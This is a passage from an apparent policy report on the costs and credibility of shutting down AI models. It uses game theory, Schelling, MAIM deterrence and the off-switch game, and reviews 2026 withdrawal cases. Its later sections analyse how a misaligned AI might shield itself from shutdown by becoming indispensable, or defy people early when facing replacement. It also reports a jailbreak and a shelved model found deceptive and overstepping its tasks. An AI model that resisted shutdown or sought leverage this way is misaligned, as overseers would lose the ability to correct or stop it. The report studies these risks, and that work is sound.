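Debt also makes it more expensive to shut down a model. Suppose a developer earns most of its income from one model, has $6 billion in cash, and must pay $1.5 billion a month in rent and interest on its data centres. If officials order it to withdraw the model, it loses most of its income, and its cash would cover these payments for four months. A two-week shutdown would be a nuisance to its lenders, but a six-month one could bankrupt the company and cause them losses. A government that owned part of the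 company would lose money too. Its stake might give it more say over the company's decisions, but would also give it another reason not to order a shutdown.

A government can decide separately whether to rescue an AI company and whether to stop its model. It could let the shareholders lose everything while a new owner kept the model running, or it could withdraw a dangerous model and lend the company enough to survive.

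### Work that depends on AI

Regulators feared Continental's failure largely because other banks relied on its services. An AI developer is in a similar position if other companies build its model into their products. Those companies could come to depend on the model in much the same way as in the flood plain example. If they expect that no official would dare to switch off a model that hospitals and banks rely on, they have little reason to pay for a fallback. Once most of them have no fallback, officials are in fact afraid to switch the model off.

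Farhi and Tirole's argument applies here too. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a fallback costs a firm $2 million a year and would save it $100 million in a shutdown. The fallback is worth buying if the chance of a shutdown is above 2% a year. While few firms depend on the model, officials would be fairly willing to stop it, and the chance might be 5%, so the fallback would be worth the money. If most firms depend on the model and have no fallback, the chance might drop to 0.5%, and buying one would waste money. Firms have other reasons to prepare, since accidental outages happen whatever officials decide, and some financial regulators already make banks plan for the loss of a technology supplier. But a fallback that gets a firm through a one-day outage may be useless a month into a shutdown.

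The good reasons for rescuing banks don't justify leaving a dangerous AI model running. The main danger of a failing bank is that it may stop working, and a rescue prevents that, whereas a misaligned AI is dangerous because it keeps working. If an AI developer went bankrupt, a court could keep the servers running and sell them to another company, much as regulators do with a bridge bank, and customers might hardly notice. But if the model itself were dangerous, the sale wouldn't help, because the buyer would get the same model with the same faults.

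Officials might still be more reluctant to stop an AI system than to resolve a bank. The Swiss turned down a plan that was meant to keep Credit Suisse's services running, which an AI shutdown would not do. However, they had an alternative they preferred, and they had to act because the bank was about to run out of cash. A bank run forces a decision within days, whereas a dangerous AI system may go on working well and earning money, with no deadline for deciding whether to stop it.

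Moving customers to a rival's model would be the nearest equivalent to the UBS merger. It would end the dangerous service and spare users most of the disruption, if the rival had enough computers and its model did not have the same fault. But if nearly everyone moved to the one remaining developer, officials would face the problem that the Swiss now have, because nobody could take over that developer's customers if its own model turned out to be dangerous.

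## When a threat to shut down AI is believable

A threat is credible if those making it would find it worthwhile to carry out if the other side defied them. Officials can avoid the losses from a shutdown if threatening one persuades an AI operator to do as they ask. But the operator can estimate those losses too, and has little reason to obey if officials would clearly lose more by shutting the system down than by giving in.

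The economist Schelling (1960) points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a promise burdens the person who made it when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails, because it then has to be carried out. People who make threats therefore want to look certain to carry them out, but if a threat fails they would often prefer not to.

### A shutdown game

Suppose a government orders an operator to stop its AI model from acting without human approval, and threatens to shut the model down otherwise. The operator can comply or refuse. If it refuses, the government can either shut the model down or tolerate the refusal. The costs in this example are invented and given in billions of dollars.

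| Operator | Government | Cost to operator | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Does nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Defies | Tolerates it | 0 | 4 |
| Defies | Shuts the model down | 8 | 10 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. Once the operator has defied the order, the government loses 4 if it tolerates the defiance and 10 if it shuts the model down, so it tolerates the defiance. The operator foresees this and defies the order, which avoids the loss of 2 from complying. The threat is therefore not believable, even though the government has full formal leverage.

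Now suppose that hospitals and banks have prepared fallbacks, which cut the government's loss from a shutdown to 3. The government would now shut the AI down if the operator defied it, so the operator complies and loses 2 instead of 8. The fallbacks save the government 4 even though nobody ever uses them, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for them. A shutdown would hurt the operator no more than before, but the government's own loss is now small enough for it to order one. Schelling observed that even a threat to smash an old car with a new one can work if the other driver believes it.

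In this game, fallbacks that cut the government's loss from a shutdown only to 5 would be useless, because it would still lose less by tolerating defiance. A real operator would know less about the government's losses. It should comply if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 25%, because a 25% chance of losing 8 is an expected loss of 2, the same as its loss from complying. Partial preparation can therefore help by making the operator less sure that the government will give in.

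The empty threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. Even with a shutdown cost of 10, the operator complies and the government plans to punish defiance in one such equilibrium, because the government never has to act on its plan. In 1965 Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test called subgame perfection, according to Econlib. Each plan must be the best one from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. The planned shutdown fails this test, as does a government's promise never to rescue a bank.

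### Making an empty threat believable

If a government cannot reduce its cost below 10, it needs some other reason to choose a shutdown, because a shutdown costs it 6 more than tolerating defiance.

A government could try to remove its own choice by installing an automatic shutdown for a defined breach. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, mentions a similar arrangement in trade, where rules automatically impose tariffs when another country subsidises its exports. But a false alarm would cause a loss of 10 even though nobody had defied an order. During the Cold War, American bombers flew towards their targets in a crisis but had to wait at agreed points for an explicit order to attack, so that a communications failure would not start a war. Officials would want a similar safeguard for AI, and an operator who knew about it would expect them to use it to prevent the shutdown.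 A law that requires a shutdown has the same weakness, because legislators can suspend it.

A government can delegate the shutdown decision to someone who minds the cost less. If a shutdown would cost the public 10, a safety agency that answers only for accidents might count 3 of that, so operators would believe its threats. But the agency would also order that shutdown to prevent a harm of 3.1. The government would soon want to overrule it, and operators would complain directly to ministers.

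A government may carry out a threat against one operator to build a reputation that deters others. In the game, carrying out the threat leaves the government 6 worse off than tolerating defiance, but each later operator who complies as a result leaves it 4 better off. It should therefore carry out the threat if it expects to deter at least two others. Selten's chain store paradox shows how this reasoning can fail. A chain of shops might start a price war against its first competitor to deter rivals in other towns. In the last town there would be no one left to deter, so the chain would tolerate a competitor there. The competitor in the second-last town can work this out and see that a price war there would deter no one either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Real companies often do start price wars, perhaps because they rarely know which town is the last.

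Slantchev adds that reputation works only if people expect to keep dealing with one another and reputation carries over from one issue to the next. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. A government that has withdrawn a chatbot has not shown that it would withdraw a system that hospitals need. And if the danger is that AI will take control permanently, there may be no later case in which a reputation could help.

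Schelling also suggested dividing a threat into small steps. Ending all foreign aid to a country may be too painful for the threat to be believed, but a small cut for each small misuse of money is plausible, and making the first few cuts makes the threat of further cuts more believable. Officials could likewise stop an AI operator from taking new customers, then restrict one function, and withdraw the model only if those steps failed. The early steps have to do little harm compared with the violations they punish. Splitting a shutdown that does 10 units of harm into ten steps that do 1 unit each does not make the threat more believable if tolerating each tenth of the violation does only 0.4 units of harm.

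The operator can also split its defiance into small steps, which strategists call salami tactics. It could give the model a little more freedom with each update, never enough to justify a shutdown. While these steps add up, more customers may come to depend on the model or a dangerous AI may spread.

### Leaving the shutdown to chance

Two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to tip it over unless the other rows. The other doesn't believe the threat, since both would drown. But the first person can start rocking the boat, which creates a risk that it will tip over whether or not anyone wants it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

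Suppose that defying the government's order set off a process with a 30% chance of shutting the model down. The operator would expect to lose 30% of 8, or 2.4, so it would rather comply and lose 2. The government would expect to lose

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

That is still 1.8 more than the 4 the government loses by tolerating defiance, so it needs some other reason to carry out the threat. With a certain shutdown, the difference would be 6. If backing down would also damage the government's reputation by 2, it would take the 30% risk of a shutdown but would not order a certain one.

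The smaller threat also does less damage when it fails. Suppose half of all operators would defy any threat, because they misunderstand it or can't comply. The government would lose 5 on average if it threatened a certain shutdown, which is worse than the 4 it would lose by making no threat. With the 30% threat, it would lose only 2.9.

A partial threat has less of an advantage over a threat of certain war if only a large risk will make the opponent back down. In one of Slantchev's examples, the weaker kind of opponent backs down only when the risk of war is above 80%. The defender can then use a partial threat if it thinks the opponent is up to 83% likely to be the tougher kind. The limit for a threat of certain war is 80%.

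The process also has to be outside the government's control, because officials who could halt it would do so at the last moment. To give up control, they might refer the dispute to a court that could rule either way. But a process that nobody controls can also shut down the AI by accident after the operator has complied, and a 5% chance of this would give the government an expected loss of 0.5. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* warns that human emotions can add chance in ways that rational bargaining theory does not predict. And if the AI itself is the danger, a 30% chance of a shutdown leaves a 70% chance that the danger continues.

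### Threatening a developer

A government can often threaten a developer with penalties that hurt its owners and managers but not its customers, such as the fines in some bills now under discussion. Carrying out such a threat does the public little harm, so it is easier to believe than a threat of shutdown. It may be enough to make a developer accept inspections, but a fine does not stop a dangerous model.

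Schelling advised attaching threats to visible acts, for example by threatening to punish people for carrying a weapon rather than for using it. A threat to shut down AI could likewise depend on whether the developer lets inspectors in by a deadline, which would be hard to dispute, rather than on whether its model is dangerous, which the developer could argue about for months.

He wrote that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. When a shutdown costs the government 3, the developer complies and loses 2. If the developer could raise the government's cost above 4 by spending less than 2, perhaps by selling to hospitals at a discount, it would lose less by doing so and then defying the order. Ordinary sales can have the same effect even if the developer has no such plan.

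### Threatening a rival state

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposed form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack. But MAIM relies on sabotaging a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliation.

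The threat is plausible because a rival would bear less of the harm from a shutdown than the AI's owners, and might lose more by tolerating the project than by attacking it. A state that expected to be at the mercy of another country's superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) might accept some risk of war to prevent that. Attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to bombing data centres and wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest attacks gives the target a chance to back down. To keep this standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to communicate, build data centres away from cities, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services.

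*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. For example, states must agree on what counts as crossing the line and be able to see when a rival crosses it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. But *Refining MAIM* argues that developers approach this point gradually, as each new model takes over a little more of the research, so a rival would struggle to show that any one step had crossed the line.

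Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept going more slowly, though a few exercises are weak evidence. A delay might satisfy a state that only wants to keep up, but it would not be enough to prevent superintelligence altogether.

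AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes spies could make. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm, which needs no new buildings. Senior officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack.

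*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if better security made AI projects very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, a dangerously unstable situation. That threat would also be harder to believe than a threat to hack, because a missile attack would have far worse consequences for the attacker.

Supporters think governments can fix many of these problems. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states can get better at monitoring rival projects and disrupting them. MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals can watch a chip factory much more easily than a research programme. But a state that acted so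 early would have less evidence of danger to justify an attack, and people would wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

### How being indispensable protects an AI

People would shut down a misaligned AI to stop it, whether or not the threat of shutdown had influenced it beforehand. The threat could influence the AI only if the AI knew about it and cared what happened afterwards. A model that pursues a high score on its current task regardless of the consequences may not care enough to be deterred.

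An AI that did reason about its overseers could benefit from being useful. Suppose it takes the operator's place in the shutdown game. People will switch it off for misconduct if they lose 3 from a shutdown, but not if they lose more than 4. The AI can gain this protection by doing good work for many people, which its developer and users want anyway, without resisting or disobeying anyone.

The cost of a shutdown can strongly protect a system, because the threshold for shutting it down rises in proportion to that cost. If a system becomes a hundred times as costly to switch off, people must consider the same danger a hundred times as likely before they act.

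Overseers who watched only for disobedience would not notice an AI's protection from shutdown growing, because a well-meaning AI and a misaligned one could gain it by behaving in the same way. They would also have to measure how hard each system was to replace. Competition limits this protection, because the economy's general dependence on AI does little to protect a model that customers can easily replace.

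### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would want people to keep the ability to switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth an unknown amount, U, to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

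Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that U is 10 and a 30% chance that it is −10. If a shutdown is worth 0 and the human always chooses correctly, the robot's options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the human: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot waits, because the human will stop it only when the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

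Human mistakes weaken this incentive. If the human chooses wrongly with probability m, waiting is worth 7 − 10m, which is better than acting at once as long as m is below 30%, the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot certain that the action was good would have a reason to bypass any human who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers cannot just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would be much less useful.

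The result is little reassurance about misaligned AI, because the robot in the game already wants what is best for the human. A system with different goals would gain nothing from her judgement. The game also assumes that she is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might prefer to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

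A harmful shutdown changes the robot's incentives even if the robot is well-meaning. Suppose switching it off would leave the human 20 worse off. She would then rationally allow an action that leaves her only 10 worse off, so she would never use the switch. Waiting would be worth 4 to the robot, the same as acting at once, so it would no longer have a reason to preserve the switch. The incentive that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe therefore depends on people being willing to switch the robot off.

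### When a believable threat backfires

Schelling observed that a threat also needs an implied promise that those who comply will be safe. Someone who expects to be punished either way has little reason to obey and may have a reason to hide or act first.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model has broken into another company's computers, and that the developer would lose 8 units of value if officials shut the model down. If officials shut down half of the models whose developers report such incidents, a developer that reports loses 4 on average. If officials would discover only 20% of unreported incidents and always respond with a shutdown, a developer that stays quiet loses 1.6 on average. Shutting down a larger share of reported models would give developers even more reason to stay quiet. Officials could make reporting worthwhile by shutting down fewer than 20% of reported models,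 or by getting much better at finding unreported incidents.

Fear of being attacked can lead a state to attack first. Schelling imagines a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. According to AI Frontiers, countries that think a rival is close to superintelligence are likely to face similar pressure. Slantchev describes how such pressure contributed to war in 1914, when Russia and Germany each mobilised partly out of fear of being caught unprepared.

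A misaligned AI might also act early if it had little to lose. Suppose it cares only about continuing to run. If good behaviour gives it a 90% chance of that, defying people is worthwhile only if it would succeed more than 90% of the time. If it expects people to replace it soon, and good behaviour gives it only a 5% chance, a 6% chance of success is enough. People can't easily promise it safety in return for obedience, because they may need to withdraw a model that has done nothing wrong. They could promise to store the model instead of deleting it, but nobody knows whether a particular AI would value that.

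The danger that an AI will act first may be greatest while people are still preparing fallbacks, because the AI could foresee that they will soon be able to withstand a shutdown. This is a reason to prepare fallbacks while AI systems are still too weak to gain much by acting first.

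## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

Developers routinely retire old AI models once most customers have moved to newer ones. They have seldom had to withdraw a model people still wanted, and governments have seldom forced them to. The best-documented case is from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

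Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations that used it to defend their software against hackers. Fable was available to everyone and had automatic filters to block requests that might help an attacker.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). He then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about it and said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening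 and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Events moved quickly on Friday 12 June (all times are Eastern):

- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable.
- At 1 pm, by Anthropic's account, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not explain.
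- At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls.
- By about 10 pm, users had lost access.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's side told reporters that the warning came without any earlier sign of concern. Either way, the company defied the government's threat and kept the models running until the government followed through with a legal order. Officials probably expected a shutdown to cause little disruption, since hardly anyone could have come to depend on a model released that Tuesday.

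The evidence was weak. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify flaws in some software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report.

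If eight other models could write the same code, withdrawing Fable did almost nothing to keep that code from attackers. In the formula for the shutdown threshold, e would be close to zero, and even a cheap shutdown would be hard to justify. Officials were apparently more worried about the capabilities that the safeguards blocked. One told Axios that no other company's model was as capable as Mythos, so none of them posed the same threat. On that view, the jailbreak suggested that somebody might soon find a better one, and the order allowed more time to respond. A US official said the government had also run its own tests, but it did not publish them.

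### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or in Anthropic's own office. Under the "deemed export" rule, the government treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as exporting it, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic cut off everyone's access because it could not check users' nationality.

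The broad effect of this seemingly narrow order was probably intended. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to come offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Officials seem to have used the nationality rule because it was the legal tool available.

The legal basis for the Commerce Department's export control order was doubtful. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. The government never published the order, according to Just Security's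 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it within five hours. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons not to fight. Officials can therefore have usable leverage even when their legal authority is in doubt, if the developer would rather comply than go to court. A poorer company with less to lose might have kept its model running until a court ruled.

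### What customers lost, and how the models came back

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure is probably the number of people who could have used Fable, not the number who relied on it. All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which had been its best general model the week before. Most customers could return to it or try a rival's model.

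The organisations using Mythos 5 for security work probably lost more, since Anthropic considered the model better than any other at finding software flaws. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, but the order did not stop its American staff from running the models. Customers therefore lost the models without a full shutdown.

By Sunday, Anthropic had sent senior engineers to Washington. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with present methods. By Tuesday, the talks had stalled. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate.

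On 26 June the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

The main change to Fable was a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests, so users were still paying part of the cost after the model came back. Anthropic made several promises as well:

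- to give the government early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that it can test them before release
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work on a common industry standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is

The government accepted much less than safeguards that nobody could bypass. The filter stops one known technique, and Anthropic says making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. If the danger was that someone would eventually get past Fable's safeguards, that danger remained when the controls ended. The promises may be more useful than the filter, because they give officials a chance to object before customers start using a model.

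The order may also have changed how other developers behaved. OpenAI put its next model, GPT-5.6, on hold while it discussed the release with officials every day. One person told Axios that the letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now want to cross the White House. This lends some support to the idea that carrying out one threat makes later threats more believable. However, the later cases also concerned new models that nobody depended on yet.

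### The Pentagon gives up Claude

The same government found it much harder to stop using Claude itself. The US military had used Claude since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). By early 2026, Claude was part of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps choose targets.

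The break began with a contract dispute. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to insist that suppliers allow "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic refused on 26 February because it wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude suppliers it considers a threat to its systems.

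The Pentagon wanted to give up Claude partly because it feared that Anthropic could stop the model from working. Its stated concern was that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform military tasks. No accident or test result prompted the decision. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he became alarmed when Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the American raid on Venezuela in January. He wondered what would happen if the software stopped working or refused an order during the next operation, and told Hegseth that the department was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative", according to Fortune (2026).

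Hegseth announced that military contractors must end all business with Anthropic immediately, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He gave his own department longer, with six months for Anthropic to hand over its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days (by 2 September).

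The US military reportedly went on using Claude in its war with Iran despite the ban (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). On 17 March the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving those operations to something else, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some defence start-ups had begun replacing Claude within days of the ban, McNamee wrote for the news site Capital Brief.

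The military was slower to remove Claude, for the same reasons that any old system is hard to replace. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reported that Maven relied on many instructions and procedures built with Claude. Staff had to remove each connection separately, and any replacement needed security approval to run on a classified network. An expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Operators had also spent months learning which mistakes Claude tends to make, and a new model would make different ones.

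On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven, which had moved some months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The whole change took about seven months.

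Michael said the change had "been great", that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that they found Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. He was defending his own decision, so his praise is weak evidence, but the replacements evidently worked well enough for the military to use them. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The phase-out does not show how disruptive a sudden stop would have been, because officials avoided most of the disruption by taking seven months and keeping Claude running until its replacements were ready.

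That was reasonable if they thought the risk was moderate, but it would have been reckless if they had believed Claude might sabotage a military operation at any moment. Anthropic complained in court that the department called Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Federal agencies were also among those that regained access to Mythos in June, four months after the president told them all to stop using Anthropic's products.

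Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, but the court said that possible financial harm to one company did not justify having judges manage military technology during a war. In August a judge in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

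The Washington court upheld the designation in its own case on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

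Government lawyers have also retreated from the total ban on contractors that Hegseth announced. They told a court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley. So the dispute has mainly ended one large customer's use of Claude. It did not stop the model from running for anyone else, and it would have done little to protect the public from a dangerous model.

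### Italy blocks ChatGPT

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for using that data to train the model and no check on users' ages. It also cited inaccurate answers about people and a recent leak of users' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. It restored the service on 28 April with essentially the same model, after publishing more information about how it used data, giving people a way to object and asking users to confirm their age.

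In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to measure what people lose when an AI system suddenly disappears. They tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere to rule out causes that affected all of Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days, a loss of about one day's work per programmer, and then recovered.

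Some of the recovery came from people evading the block. Italians searched more for software that hides a user's location and made more use of Tor, a network that does the same. Many programmers may have regained access to ChatGPT this way instead of learning to work without it. Hiding their location would not restore access if the developer withdrew a model everywhere.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later expanded the study to more than 36,000 users and got different results. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The earlier finding that output halved is therefore not a reliable estimate of the loss. In both versions the effects were brief, but ChatGPT was new, and few firms had cut staff or rebuilt their work around it.

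### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, the day it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it thought it had a better product, not because the model was dangerous, and no regulator was involved. The replacement was excellent by ordinary measures, but people who valued GPT-4o's personality did not accept it as a substitute. The cost of bringing the model back was small, so OpenAI had little reason to resist. It might have resisted longer if it had believed the model was about to cause a disaster, but the protesters would have been no less upset.

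On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because free users could not choose it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves, so keeping the model had also become riskier.

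### Stopping before release or training

A developer that stops a model before release takes nothing away from customers. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

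This is the clearest case of a company withholding a model because of the model's own behaviour. The evidence was internal test results, which would probably have caused a long argument if millions of people had already been using the model. OpenAI lost some sales and perhaps some ground to its rivals. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic paused at an even earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Customers kept every model they already had.

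The delay may also do very little to slow the industry. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its response to Amodei's essay that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not stopped training. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that nobody can yet check, but it is similar to the earlier estimate that removing any one company would slow AI development by less than 10%. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to fix a fault in its own model.

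### Did longer use make withdrawal more costly?

If a shutdown does more harm when people depend on the system, the systems that people had used longest and had the fewest alternatives to should have been the hardest to withdraw.

| System | Time in use | Alternatives | Speed of withdrawal | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days | Older Claude models and rivals | 9 hours after the ultimatum | Fable back after 19 days |
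| Claude at the Pentagon | About 2 years | None ready for much of the classified work | About 7 months | Still excluded |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 months | A few rivals, and ways around the block | About a day | Back after 4 weeks |
| GPT-4o, first removal | 15 months | GPT-5 | Immediate | Back within days for subscribers |
| GPT-4o, retirement | 21 months | Several newer models | 2 weeks' notice | Still retired |
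| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | Earlier OpenAI models | Before release | Successor released in November |

The two Claude cases fit this prediction well. Officials withdrew a three-day-old model worldwide in one evening, but needed seven months to remove a two-year-old one from a single department. However, the cases differ in other ways too. The Pentagon has unusually strict security rules, was fighting a war, and chose a gradual phase-out, while Anthropic had to obey at once.

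GPT-4o became easier to withdraw over time. OpenAI's first attempt to remove it failed, but the final retirement succeeded, after most users had moved to newer models. Whether users have acceptable alternatives therefore seems to matter more than how long a system has been in use. Withdrawal becomes harder over time if people build their work around a system, as they did with Maven, and easier if they move to other systems.

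The speed of a withdrawal is also a poor measure of how disruptive it is. The Pentagon withdrew slowly because officials were limiting the disruption, and nobody knows what an overnight stop would have done to operations in Iran. Only the Italian ban has a careful estimate of lost output, and the two versions of that estimate conflict.

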